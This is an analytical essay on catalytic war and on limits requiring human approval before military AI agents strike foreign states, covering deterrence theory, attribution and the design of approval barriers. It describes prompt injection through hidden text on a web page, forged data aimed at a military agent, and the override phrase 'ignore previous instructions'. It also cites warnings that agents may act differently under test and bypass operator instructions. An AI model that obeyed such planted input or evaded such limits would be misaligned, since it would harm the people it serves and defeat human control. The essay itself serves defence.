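# Limits on AI agents' authority to strike foreign states, and the prevention of catalytic war

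## Catalytic war and the limits meant to prevent it

A catalytic war is a war between two states that a third party deliberately starts. The third party can be a government, a terrorist organisation or any other group that expects to gain from the fighting and hides its role in starting it. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst starts a reaction without being changed by it. According to the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, the main fear during the Cold War was that a small or new nuclear power would push the United States and the Soviet Union into a nuclear exchange, but this never happened.

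Military AI agents have revived the worry about catalytic war. These systems take in reports and sensor data, plan, and act through the tools their operators have connected, which may include weapons and cyber software. If an agent can start an attack by itself, someone who controls its inputs may be able to choose the target. One proposed safeguard is to forbid agents to start strikes on foreign states without a person's prior approval.

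### Accident, inadvertence, pre-emption and catalysis

Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are in a crisis, and one of A's missile-warning radars goes dead. A's commanders conclude that an attack has begun and launch at B.

If the radar failed because a transformer burned out, the war is accidental, since nobody meant to do anything to the radar. If B bombed an ordinary anti-aircraft post without knowing that the same power line fed the radar, it is inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act has a result that its author did not foresee. If saboteurs from a third state, C, cut the line and left traces pointing to B in order to start the war, the war is catalytic. A's commanders see the same blank screen in all three cases. The cases differ in what others intended, and A may have only minutes to find that out. Attribution, the work of establishing who carried out an attack, usually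 takes much longer.

Pre-emption means striking first in the belief that the enemy is about to strike, and it explains why A would launch instead of waiting for the radar to come back. In *The Arms Race and Its Hazards*, the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn (1960) argued that a leader who thinks an enemy attack is very likely may prefer to strike first and accept a certain but fairly small retaliatory blow than risk a much more destructive first one. Each side can reach that conclusion without wanting war, just because it suspects that the other is reaching it too.

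Kahn's example was an American submarine that launches missiles at the United States by mistake. The Soviets might see the explosions, not know where the missiles came from, and decide that waiting was too dangerous. The Americans might know that the Soviets were innocent and still feel pressed to attack, because they could not be sure what the Soviets had seen or how they would react. A third party that caused the launch through sabotage could start a war in the same way, by leading either side to strike pre-emptively.

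Writers define these categories differently. The political scientist Robert Jervis used "inadvertent" for wars that states could have avoided without sacrificing their core values, which would include most catalytic wars. An article in War on the Rocks groups accidental, inadvertent and catalytic escalation together as unintentional. That is fair enough from the point of view of the two states fighting, but it hides the feature that matters most for prevention, which is that someone causes a catalytic war deliberately. Unlike a faulty transformer, that party can study the radar's operators and try again with a better forgery.

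### Kahn, Kobe and the doubters

States tried to set their rivals against each other long before nuclear weapons existed. In 1791 Catherine the Great told her secretary that she was racking her brains to push the courts of Vienna and Berlin into French affairs, so that she would have a free hand elsewhere. In the version nuclear strategists described, the war could be destructive enough to remove both rivals at once, and might move too fast for them to notice who had arranged it.

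Kahn did much to bring such questions to public attention. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) grew out of twelve hours of lectures at Princeton and sold 30,000 copies, according to *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010). In the article he published the same year, Kahn listed five ways a nuclear war could begin: accident, threats one side made too firmly to withdraw, deliberate calculation, escalation from a smaller conflict, and catalysis. He listed them roughly from most to least probable, with catalytic war last. He offered no data for this ranking and conceded that nobody could realistically estimate the likelihood of accidental war, which he listed first.

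In the usual version, as Kahn described it, the third, fourth or fifth strongest power arranges for the top two to knock each other out and so moves up two places. Kahn gave two reasons for thinking this implausible. The risks to the provoker were so great that it was hard to believe any government would adopt such a plan and carry it out. More important, he thought, the superpowers would probably adopt "slow reacting systems with a lot of stops in them" before any decision for all-out war, and a third party would have to get its provocation past every stop. He did not rule this out for a provoker that tried hard enough and was capable enough.

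Kahn took a different provoker more seriously, a desperate country with a problem that only a wider war could solve. He imagined India losing a war to China and looking for any way to get the United States to strike China and Russia. He also imagined China, hard pressed over Taiwan, telling the Russians that it would attack the United States the next day and that they might as well join in, since the Americans would hit them regardless. In this second case China announces its plan and relies on the Soviet Union's position to draw it into the war, so the case is catalytic in Kahn's sense but not in the narrower sense, which requires the provoker to hide.

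The desperate or reckless ally is also the easiest version to find in current assessments. Open Nuclear Network (2026) describes how North Korean provocations could draw Washington and Beijing into confrontation through their alliance commitments. It puts the baseline probability of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China by 2030 at 1.3 percent, rising to 3.4 percent in scenarios where the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region. Both figures cover every route to an exchange, so they don't measure the risk of a provoked one separately. A North Korean provocation would count as catalytic only if Pyongyang wanted the two larger powers to fight, and as inadvertent if it drew them into war by mistake.

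Kahn was willing to stretch the definition further, to any use of military or diplomatic power that embroils larger nations. By that definition the First World War was catalytic, because Serbia and Austria set it off. The example is loose, since both countries fought in the war themselves. Kahn chose it because whichever side mobilised first was likely to win, so a defensive Russian mobilisation set off a German one. He compared this to a badly designed, quick-reacting nuclear force that an opponent's defensive moves could trigger.

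By 1962 the idea was established in the literature. Kahn's next book, *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, listed catalytic war as one of four basic categories, along with inadvertent war, miscalculation and calculated war. Kahn also warned that the spread of nuclear weapons to small nations would increase the danger of "arranged accidents", a term that aptly describes what a hidden provoker tries to produce. The same year, the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published a full article on the subject, *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962).

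Most strategists nevertheless treated catalytic war as a marginal concern. The best account of why a provocation might fail came from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) considered accidents and third-party "mischief" together. It argued that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A false alarm or a planted bomb can only trigger a decision, so the decision needs constraining. Schelling found it hard to see how anyone could stumble into full-scale war unless striking first carried a large advantage. Giving each side forces that can survive a surprise attack removes that advantage, so a leader who sees something alarming can wait for better evidence. The other side, knowing this, can relax a little too.

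Schelling distinguished a system prone to accidents from one prone to accidental war. Bombers that stay in the air around the clock may well have more mishaps than bombers on the ground. But a state with part of its force safely airborne has less reason to panic over an ambiguous warning, so the extra mishaps need not make war more likely. The test for any safeguard against catalytic war is likewise whether it lowers the risk of war. Reducing false signals helps, and so does limiting what a false signal can set off.

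The reasons for doubting catalytic war therefore depended on circumstances that can change. In 1960 the obvious way to provoke a superpower was to explode a nuclear weapon, which required having one and avoiding detection in the investigation afterwards. Forged data costs far less than a nuclear weapon and is harder to trace. *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (Johnson, 2021) revived the concept, which many had considered unworkable, largely on the ground that such methods put provocation within reach of more actors. Kahn's other reason, the stops, holds only while states keep the stops in place, and a military that lets a machine go from warning to attack without human approval has removed some of them.

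### Agents and what they read

Weapons that go off automatically are not new. A landmine explodes when something presses on it, and its designer chose both the condition and the response in advance. Kahn imagined an extreme version called the Doomsday Machine, a computer linked to thousands of sensors across the United States and programmed to destroy the earth if, for example, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Because the machine has only one condition and one response, anyone trying to trigger it falsely would have to cause the explosions or make the sensors register explosions that hadn't happened.

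Unlike a tripwire, an AI agent works out its own steps toward a goal set by its operators, such as protecting a fleet or finding the source of a cyberattack. It may read intelligence summaries, compare them with satellite images, query a database, and then choose which tools to use and in what order. Because no engineer has specified in advance every situation in which it will act, an agent is far more useful than a tripwire in unforeseen conditions, but its operators also cannot list beforehand all the inputs that would lead it to attack.

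Kahn's satirical Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine comes closer to this. Its computer would be "well informed" about world affairs, hold a detailed code of acts forbidden to the Soviets, and destroy the world if they violated it. Kahn objected that nobody could draw an unambiguous line around all the forbidden acts, so the first difference in interpretation would end the world. Much less is at stake in each judgement made by an agent with conventional weapons, but it too has to interpret what counts as a violation, and a hostile party can try to influence that interpretation.

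The means of doing so is manipulated input, which is false or hostile data or text that someone places where an agent will read it, in order to change what the agent does. For example, suppose a man asks an AI shopping assistant to find him the best cheap kettle. One seller has added a line to its product page, in white letters on a white background, telling AI systems to rank its kettle first. The man never sees the line, but the assistant processes it with the rest of the page and may treat it as an instruction and recommend a poor kettle. The seller didn't need to break into the assistant or steal a password, because it could write the line on its own page and knew that AI systems would read it.

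An intercepted message, a doctored image or a false radar track might manipulate a military agent into choosing the wrong target. Some manipulated inputs contain a hidden instruction. Others contain only false information, and an agent could respond to it exactly as its designers intended and still attack the wrong state.

### The position of the person

Discussions of autonomous weapons usually describe human control by a person's place relative to the "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. An agent might, for example, identify a missile launcher on foreign soil and propose to destroy it. With a human in the loop, the agent strikes only if an officer approves. With a human on the loop, it strikes unless an officer vetoes the strike in time. With the human out of the loop, no officer takes part in that decision, though somebody decided earlier to deploy the system on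 those terms.

The difference matters when the officer does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or a broken radio link. The launcher then survives if the officer is in the loop, but is destroyed if the officer is only on the loop. A third party trying to start a war would much prefer the second arrangement, because confusion or delay could then keep the officer from stopping the strike.

Kahn faulted the Doomsday Machine on the same point. He listed six qualities to look for in a deterrent and found that the machine would probably match or beat any rival on five, including cheapness and resistance to accidents. It failed on the sixth, control, because if deterrence broke down there would be "no chance of human intervention, control, and final decision". In two years of briefings, he found that almost all senior officers and civilian officials rejected the device. The few people it attracted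 were mostly scientists and engineers.

States have thought hardest about human control in nuclear command and control. The term covers the people, procedures and equipment through which a country's leaders learn of an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to their nuclear forces. It includes early-warning satellites and radars, and the communication links to submarines and missile crews. The system has to satisfy what specialists call the "always-never" rule, which requires that the weapons always be ready when a legitimate authority gives the order and that nobody ever use them by accident or without authority. These requirements conflict, because each extra lock that prevents a wrongful launch could also block a legitimate one.

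Keeping AI away from the launch decision has wide support, and an Arms Control Association review of Johnson's later book calls it the emerging conventional wisdom. But a rule about launches covers only part of the danger. Many modern warning and communication systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, as the Modern War Institute notes. An agent with no nuclear role could disable one of these systems in a cyber operation, and the state that owned the system might reasonably fear an imminent nuclear attack.

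### The proposed limit

For that reason the proposal covers more than nuclear weapons. It would bar a military AI agent from beginning a strike on a foreign state, or taking any other action likely to change whether or how states are at war, unless a person entitled to order that action has specifically approved it beforehand. A rule of this kind, or a technical barrier that enforces it, is an authority limit. The agent could still watch, analyse and recommend. A commander could not satisfy the rule with a general permission issued weeks earlier, because the approval has to be for the particular act.

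Governments have accepted parts of the idea. In the Lima statement of 16 November 2024, the United States and China affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding, which the US Treasury Secretary reported on 20 November 2026, concerns AI acting alone in "major military actions".

Whether the limit would prevent a catalytic war depends first on whether it blocks the provocation. It restores one of Kahn's stops, but the person at that stop may be looking at the same forged evidence as the agent, and may have only a minute to judge it. Prevention also depends on whether the limit lasts once a war has begun and each side fears that the enemy's machines now act without human approval. In 1960, Schelling considered what would be demanded of a national leader if warning systems left fifteen minutes for a response. The leader might prove too indecisive,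 he wrote, or "too wise, to act with the alacrity of an electronic computer". A government that expects to lose its forces in those fifteen minutes has a reason to let the computer act.

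## How a third party could start a war through an AI agent

Suppose a third state, C, wants A and B to fight. C creates false evidence that B is attacking A or is about to. A's AI agent or the analysts who work with it treat the evidence as genuine. A acts against B, and B blames A and responds. Neither discovers C's role before the fighting has given both their own reasons to continue.

C needs all five of these links to hold, so their chances multiply. If each link had a 50 percent chance of holding, the plan would work about 3 percent of the time, and at 80 percent per link it would work about a third of the time. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how moderately better odds at every link can turn a far-fetched plan into a serious one. A and B can defeat the plan by making any single link very unlikely to hold. C may be able to try more than once. Twenty independent attempts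 at 3 percent each would give C nearly an even chance of at least one success, although in practice a forgery that A exposed would make the next one harder.

### What C needs, and what could stop it

C first has to know what A is watching for, and then place convincing false evidence where A's agent will read it. The forgery must fit what A already suspects, so it is more likely to work during a crisis, and the best state to impersonate is one with a bad record. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes a cyberattack during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics, which American authorities attributed to Russian military intelligence. The attackers used North Korean internet addresses, casting suspicion on a country already notorious for hacking. They wanted to escape blame rather than start a war, but C would need the same skill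 at impersonation. A can make C's task harder by deciding in advance which sources its agent may treat as grounds for action, and by guarding those sources.

A then has to believe the evidence. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, the Department of Defense discovered intruders in its networks and traced them to Abu Dhabi. Its investigation, called Solar Sunrise, at first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. The timing and location had made Iraq a suspect without anyone trying to frame it. A's best protection is a second source of information that C has not compromised. An analyst who reads only the agent's summary of a forged report is not a second source.

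C also needs A to do something that B will notice and treat as hostile. An action short of a nuclear launch might be enough, such as a missile strike on a radar station or a cyber operation that blinds it. In 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, apparently the first time a state had answered a cyber threat with direct military force. If A's agent is allowed to begin such an action by itself, C needs to deceive only the agent. An authority limit, if it holds, means C must deceive an officer as well.

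After C has tricked A into blaming and striking the wrong state, B, it needs B to correctly identify A as the attacker and retaliate. B would have little doubt about who fired a missile, but it might not be able to tell who was behind a covert cyber operation. Baliga and colleagues suggest that this kind of confusion could act as a "firewall" against wider escalation, since a state that can't identify its attacker may not retaliate. B might also know who struck it and choose not to retaliate, or A might explain what happened before B responds. C can avoid some of these obstacles by deceiving both states at once, so that each thinks the other has attacked it. Johnson calls this a "double-sided catalytic attack".

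Finally, C has to stay hidden, but only until A and B are fighting over what they have done to each other. This is realistic. The Stuxnet worm made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant malfunction for more than a year, while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or saboteurs at home. European security researchers eventually found the worm. A hotline, a pause or a joint inquiry helps by giving investigators time to look for C before anyone dies. Once people have died, the truth about C might not be enough to end the war.

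### Johnson's argument

Johnson's 2021 article starts with Kahn's objection that hardly any government would risk the superpowers' revenge. Johnson adds that the United States and the Soviet Union improved their early-warning systems and their communications with each other, which made it harder for a minor power to mislead them.

The threat of punishment deters only a provoker with a country to lose. Johnson considers a terrorist group that wants chaos and cares little about surviving it. Experts still think it extremely unlikely that such a group could obtain a nuclear weapon, but with forged data it would not need one. Johnson cites a 2009 study for the International Commission on Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament, which warned that terrorists might find it easier to break into a command system than to build or buy a bomb. He therefore defines catalytic war broadly enough to include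 a false alert that persuades one or both rivals to strike first.

He says four conditions make this worse. Commanders receive more data than they can verify. States are automating more of the systems that support nuclear decisions. Forged video and audio are cheap to make and getting better. There are also now several pairs of nuclear rivals, up from one during the Cold War, and some are neighbours with very little warning time.

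His main real example is from 2016, when a website called AWD News published a false story that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded on Twitter by warning Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear-armed state too. The Israeli defence ministry then said the story was fictitious.

The episode is alarming because a senior minister of a nuclear power reacted in public to something that a phone call could have disproved. But it is weak evidence that a third party could provoke a war. The forgery fooled one man, and the only result was a tweet. No forces moved, no AI system was involved, and Johnson gives no evidence that the people behind the website wanted a war. In a second case, in 2017, someone sent fake alerts ordering American military personnel to leave the Korean peninsula. The order might have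 looked to North Korea like preparation for an attack, but nothing followed.

Johnson relies on four fictional scenarios for the rest of the chain. In the one closest to the problem of AI agents, a provoker hires hackers to fake a video of one state's commanders planning a surprise attack, and leaks it into the rival's AI-supported intelligence system. The rival escalates, and the first state, afraid of losing its leadership, escalates in turn. The story is coherent, but it assumes that a government would act on the video, which is the step that most needs proof. Johnson accepts that a threat assessment has to estimate both whether a third party can carry out the deception and whether it would lead to escalation. In the shorter version published by the Modern War Institute, he also says that a plot based on false images of missile launchers might fail if detection tools exposed the images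 or the accused state reassured its rival through a private channel.

Johnson makes a good case that forging the evidence has become cheaper and that more people can do it. He gives plausible reasons, but little evidence, for thinking the later links have weakened too. How much they have weakened depends on what states allow their machines to do with the forged evidence.

### How much a possible deceiver should lower confidence

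Even a small chance that someone is forging evidence should change how A interprets it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows by how much. The numbers here are illustrative.

Imagine 10,000 days on which A's systems watch for an attack by B. B attacks on 2 percent of them, or 200 days, and an attack produces the warning evidence 90 percent of the time, or on 180 days. On the other 9,800 days, the evidence appears by accident 0.1 percent of the time, or on about 10 days. A therefore sees the evidence on about 190 days, and B is attacking on 180 of them, so A can be about 95 percent confident that an attack is real when the evidence appears.

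Now let C be at work on 1 percent of the days, and let its forgery succeed 60 percent of the time. That adds 60 days on which the evidence appears without an attack. A now sees it on about 250 days, of which 180 are still real, and its confidence should fall to about 72 percent:

(0.02 × 0.90) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.60 + 0.97 × 0.001) ≈ 0.72

With the same sensors, an agent allowed to strike at 90 percent confidence would strike if its designers had left C out of the calculation, but would hold back if they had included C. The table shows how other changes affect the result.

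| Situation when the evidence appears | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| No deceiver | 95% |
| Deceiver at work 1% of the time | 72% |
| Same deceiver, accidental alarms ten times rarer | 75% |
| Same deceiver, a second source agrees but uses the same data | 72% |
| Same deceiver, a separate source agrees that C can rarely fool | 98% |

The last row assumes that the separate source confirms a real attack 90 percent of the time, gives an accidental alarm 0.1 percent of the time, and wrongly confirms C's forgery 5 percent of the time. Adding this source helps far more than improving the sensor, because C caused 60 of the roughly 70 false warnings in the example and only the rest were accidental.

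The calculation is easier to get wrong in a crisis. Suppose that tension raises the chance of a real attack from 2 to 10 percent. If A still puts the chance of a deceiver at 1 percent, its confidence that the attack is real rises to 93 percent after it sees the evidence. But C also prefers to act in a crisis. If the chance that C is deceiving A has also risen fivefold, to 5 percent, A's confidence should be about 74 percent, barely higher than before the crisis. Nobody knows these probabilities for real states, and the chance of a deceiver is probably the hardest to estimate, because a successful one leaves no record.

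### A model of retaliation under doubt

Once A has estimated a probability, it still has to decide what to do. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky built a game-theoretic model of this decision, mainly with cyberattacks in mind. The model has one defender and several potential attackers, at most one of whom gets an opportunity to attack and chooses whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, which may point to one attacker, several or none, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom.

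The defender can make three kinds of mistake: perceiving an attack that never happened (a false alarm), missing one that did (a detection failure), or blaming the wrong attacker (misidentification). C's plan depends on a false alarm if C fakes signs of an attack, and on misidentification if C really attacks A and leaves traces pointing to B.

Baliga and colleagues set the defender's loss from hitting an innocent party at 1 and measure the benefit of hitting the guilty one, *y*, on the same scale. If the defender thinks a suspect is guilty with probability β, it retaliates when *y* is greater than 1 − β. In the example above, A would strike B at 95 percent confidence if the benefit were more than about 0.05. At 72 percent, the benefit would have to be more than about 0.28. A state whose benefit lay between those values would go to war only if it had forgotten to consider C.

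Attackers weigh their gain against the extra chance of retaliation that an attack would bring. Each attacker's behaviour changes that risk for the others, which policy debates about one adversary at a time tend to miss. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and everybody else less, so the others can attack more safely. When one attacker in the model could imitate others, it preferred to imitate those that were already aggressive and those whose attacks were easy to detect and identify, and C would make the same choice.

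Better attribution usually, but not always, helps the defender. In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, but detecting more attacks can weaken it if the newly detected ones are hard to attribute. In one hypothetical example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia. It improves its sensors until it detects every Israeli attack, but a third of them now look Saudi. Iran is no longer sure enough that an apparently Saudi attack came from Saudi Arabia to retaliate, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. That makes Iran less sure that apparently Israeli attacks came from Israel. Iran stops retaliating against either country, and both attack whenever they can.

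The results on commitment matter most for AI agents. A defender commits itself by fixing its response to each signal in advance and then keeping to it. A doctrine that punishes commanders who depart from the planned responses can hold the defender to them, and so could rules built into an agent. In general, commitment lets the defender deter more attacks by promising to retaliate more often after at least some signals, though not necessarily after all of them.

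Another of their examples has a single attacker. A strong signal is three times as likely after an attack as without one, while an ambiguous signal appears a third of the time in either case. If the defender cannot commit to a policy in advance, it retaliates half the time after either signal, and the attacker attacks at every opportunity. If it can commit, its best policy is to retaliate three-quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the ambiguous one. Retaliating after the ambiguous signal does not deter the attacker, because attacking does not make that signal more likely. The ambiguous signal is also more often a false alarm once the firmer response to the strong signal has deterred some attacks.

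*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019) recommends aggressive retaliation when an attack's origins are clear and restraint when they aren't. Under that advice, a military agent would have no standing permission to strike on ambiguous evidence, however firm the policy on clear evidence.

The model leaves out C's motive. It assumes that no attacker gains or loses from what happens to another, whereas C gains exactly when A retaliates against B. An ordinary attacker benefits when the wrong state is blamed because it escapes punishment, but C wants B to be punished. A policy of retaliating on ambiguous evidence would therefore reward C directly, which makes the argument for restraint stronger than it is in the model. However, if A shows restraint when evidence is ambiguous, B might learn to make real attacks look ambiguous.

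The game also ends when the defender retaliates, and in it a more destructive weapon always improves deterrence. Applying that result to a catalytic crisis is risky, because B may fire back.

### Two missiles that did not start wars

Two incidents in 2022 put states roughly in A's position, although neither involved a deceiver. In each, a missile landed on a country's territory before anyone there could be sure what it meant.

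On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile, very probably a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, into Pakistan. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) reconstructs the flight from official statements. Pakistan's air force detected the missile at 18:43:43 local time, while it was still over India. It crossed the border about three minutes later and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 18:50:29. It carried no warhead and hurt nobody, though it damaged civilian property. India could not stop the missile in flight, since the BrahMos does not appear to have a self-destruct mechanism.

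Pakistani officials said that India did not use the military hotline to explain, and India made its first public statement two days later. In the meantime, Pakistan grounded military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours and reportedly put frontline bases and strike aircraft on high alert. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg News that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back, but held off because an initial assessment suggested that something was wrong (*Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike*, 2022). An Indian inquiry later blamed three air force officers for departing from procedure (Kadidal, 2022), and they lost their posts.

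Pakistan correctly identified India as the source of the missile, but it had to work out whether India had meant to fire it. Several things pointed towards an accident. India fired only one missile, which was unarmed and hit nothing of military value, and the two countries were not fighting. Pakistani officials said they had not tried to shoot it down because the rules for peacetime differ from those for war. A third party seeking to provoke a war would try to remove such grounds for doubt by choosing a tense week and an important target.

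The margin is much smaller once fighting has begun. During the May 2025 conflict, India fired a BrahMos at the Nur Khan airbase near Rawalpindi, this time deliberately. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to the Pakistani prime minister, said afterwards that Pakistan's military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead, according to OHeraldo's *Moment of Crisis*.

The other missile came down on 15 November 2022 in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border, and killed two people. Russia was bombarding Ukraine that day, and early reports said the missile was Russian. A deliberate Russian strike would have been an attack on a NATO member. The wreckage alone could not show who had fired it, because the missile was probably an S-300, a Soviet-era type that both armies used, as La Prensa Latina reported.

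NATO's ambassadors held an emergency meeting the next day. In remarks to reporters published by NATO, Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg said that there was no sign of a deliberate attack and that a Ukrainian air defence missile had probably caused the explosion. He said the alliance should wait for the investigation. Poland's president called this explanation "highly probable". Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, asked for access to the site and to his partners' data, according to DW's *Ukraine updates*.

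Przewodów resembles C's plan more than the Indian accident does, because suspicion first fell on the wrong state. The mistake lasted about a day and did no harm, since NATO could wait for an investigation and had no incoming enemy missiles forcing it to hurry. The alliance had also increased its surveillance of the area since Russia's invasion, so it did not have to rely on the wreckage.

These two cases show that governments can leave a missile strike unanswered while they find out what it was. They don't show how often governments do this, and people remember them partly because nothing worse happened. In each case, people had the chance to notice that the evidence did not fit an attack. An agent with standing permission to answer a missile with a missile would have had to notice the same thing, in a situation its designers may never have imagined.

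### The objection that leaders start wars

Many specialists think this worry is misplaced. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government is likely to hand the nuclear decision to a machine, because politicians trust their own judgement too much to give up the most important choice of their lives, and authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. It adds that militaries have little need for AI in that role. They want it for finding and hitting moving targets, while nuclear weapons are meant for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance. Johnson makes a similar concession. He thinks politics and the breakdown of bargaining between people ultimately lead to conflict, and technology complicates the process.

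The objection is persuasive for nuclear launches. If a leader must personally order a launch, C cannot cause one by deceiving only an agent, which closes the most direct route from a forged warning to nuclear war.

It does not stop C from forging evidence, or a leader from believing the forgery. The same commentary accepts that deepfakes and automated disinformation have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. Leo Keay, in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, argues that AI will affect nuclear strategy mainly by changing how people think about escalation. Keay expects this to be useful, and it may be, but a leader who uses AI to think about escalation can also be misled through it.

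Johnson (2022), in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, imagines how that could happen. A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese drone vessel at 06:30. Bots, deepfakes and false-flag operations raise tensions. An American advisory system recommends a show of force, and the White House sends a bomber. A Chinese system treats this as a sign of coming attack and recommends a limited first strike, which Chinese leaders approve at 07:50. Five minutes later the American system recommends a limited nuclear strike, and a nuclear exchange follows. Neither side has used a fully autonomous weapon, and people have authorised every attack. The story is fiction and cannot show that real leaders would follow AI advice so readily, but it is consistent with the objection's account of who gives the orders.

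The objection also doesn't cover B's response. C has always depended on B's leaders to decide for themselves how to respond, and they don't need to trust any machine to conclude that A has bombed them.

The largest gap is in conventional and cyber operations, where the objection's own evidence shows AI spreading fastest. According to AI Frontiers, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, with AI helping to track and sort them. This doesn't mean that AI systems chose to strike by themselves, but the pressure to let them is much greater in conventional and cyber operations than in nuclear forces. One wrong strike on a third country's radar would be the attack C needs from A.

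## How a limit on an agent's authority works

A could try to prevent that strike by instructing its agent never to attack another state without permission. The instruction works only while the agent follows it, and manipulated input is meant to change what the agent does. A stronger limit blocks the agent's access to the weapon, so the agent can request a strike but has no means of starting one until a person approves it.

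Much of the design for a limit on an agent's authority already exists in civilian computer security. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies, covers most of the parts. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that advice would rule out arming an agent. A military that armed one anyway would need stricter versions of the same parts.

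### From request to strike

Suppose A's agent defends an air base near the border with B. The agent concludes that a radar in B is guiding hostile aircraft and plans to disable it with a cyber operation. It sends a request with the target, method, time and evidence. It can't start the operation itself because it doesn't hold the digital key.

Software outside the agent then classifies the request by its likely effects. The agencies advise organisations to grade agents' actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. This radar is in foreign territory, so disabling it is a cross-border action. If it also warns B of incoming missiles, disabling it is a strategic action too. The software should take the radar's position and function from a database that the agent cannot edit. Otherwise a deceived agent could describe the radar as something harmless and avoid the check.

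The class determines whether a person has to approve. The agencies say that designers or operators must decide this, never the agent. The agencies also want a central check on every request. If a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker who later takes over part of it can use the permissions already granted. A central check also covers requests that arrive indirectly, for instance from a second agent that the first one created.

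A plan made of small steps is harder to catch. An agent might map a network, copy a password and change one setting. Each step looks minor, but together they blind the radar. The agencies warn that agents may combine tools in sequences nobody expected. The software therefore has to work out the combined effect of a series of requests, which is much harder than checking coordinates against a map.

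If the request needs approval, it goes to a named officer authorized to order the operation. The officer should see the agent's summary, the evidence, and where each piece of evidence came from. The agencies recommend confirming critical points against several sources. For high-stakes actions, they also suggest requiring several agents to agree before a person approves, but this adds little if all the agents have read the same forged report.

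When the officer approves, the system issues a key that works for this radar only and expires after, say, ten minutes. If the agent then decides another radar matters more, it has to start the approval process again. The key expires because circumstances change, and a strike that made sense at noon could wreck a ceasefire that began at one.

Finally, the system records the request, the evidence, the decision and the result in a log that the agent cannot alter. The agencies would also have a person review any request to delete records. If B accuses A of aggression, A can quickly establish what its agent did, who approved it and what evidence they relied on. The log is also the best place to start looking for C.

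### Why the agent cannot guard itself

Nobody should rely on training the agent to recognise manipulation instead of using the barrier, although that design would be simpler. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025.

Many websites use a language called SQL to query their databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a box meant for, say, a surname, and the database carries it out. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database never runs the surname as a command, whatever it contains. This works because databases are built to treat commands and data differently.

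A large language model, the core of most current agents, has no such division. It receives its operators' instructions and the documents it is processing as a single sequence of text, and predicts what should come next. That is why the hidden line on the kettle seller's page could work. An agent that processes intercepted radio messages has the same weakness, and the enemy writes those messages.

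Developers can train models to give priority to their operators' instructions, label outside text as data, or scan it for known attacks. David C expects such measures to reduce the danger without removing it. Scanning for a phrase like "ignore previous instructions" fails because an attacker can reword it endlessly. Programmers found a complete fix for SQL injection, but this weakness may never have one. This is an expert's judgment based on how the models work, not a measurement of how often attacks succeed. Even a low success rate would be worrying, since an attacker can keep trying.

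David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a helper that people without authority can trick into using its authority for them. Designers should assume that anyone who can reach the agent's inputs can do whatever its tools allow, and should restrict the tools with ordinary software that follows fixed rules. One rule of thumb is that a model processing information from some party should have no more privileges than that party. An agent that analyses B's radio traffic would then have no power over A's weapons, because B has none. This is a severe restriction, since studying the enemy's communications is one of the main things a military would want an agent to do.

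Software that only compares a target's coordinates with a map is immune to hidden instructions, because it doesn't process the text that contains them, but it is still vulnerable to false data. If C can falsify the coordinates, a target in B may appear to be in A, so the software needs its own source of coordinates. Even a perfect filter for hidden instructions wouldn't stop a fake radar track, because the track contains no instructions.

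Keeping the barrier outside the agent can also guard against failures that no attacker caused. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during tests, and may bypass their operators' instructions in pursuit of a goal. An agent that respected the limit in every exercise might therefore violate it in a war.

### When no answer comes

The officer may be asleep, dead or out of contact. Designers have to decide beforehand whether the agent should then hold or proceed, and an enemy can exploit either choice.

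If the agent proceeds when it loses contact with the officer, C can jam the radio link and the strike will go ahead, just as it would with an officer who is only on the loop. If the agent holds, B can jam the link before a real attack and keep A's drones out of the fight. Analysts at IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, describe a similar dilemma for a president considering nuclear use. The president can always wait for more information, but waiting may sometimes leave the country worse off, while haste may increase the risk of miscalculation.

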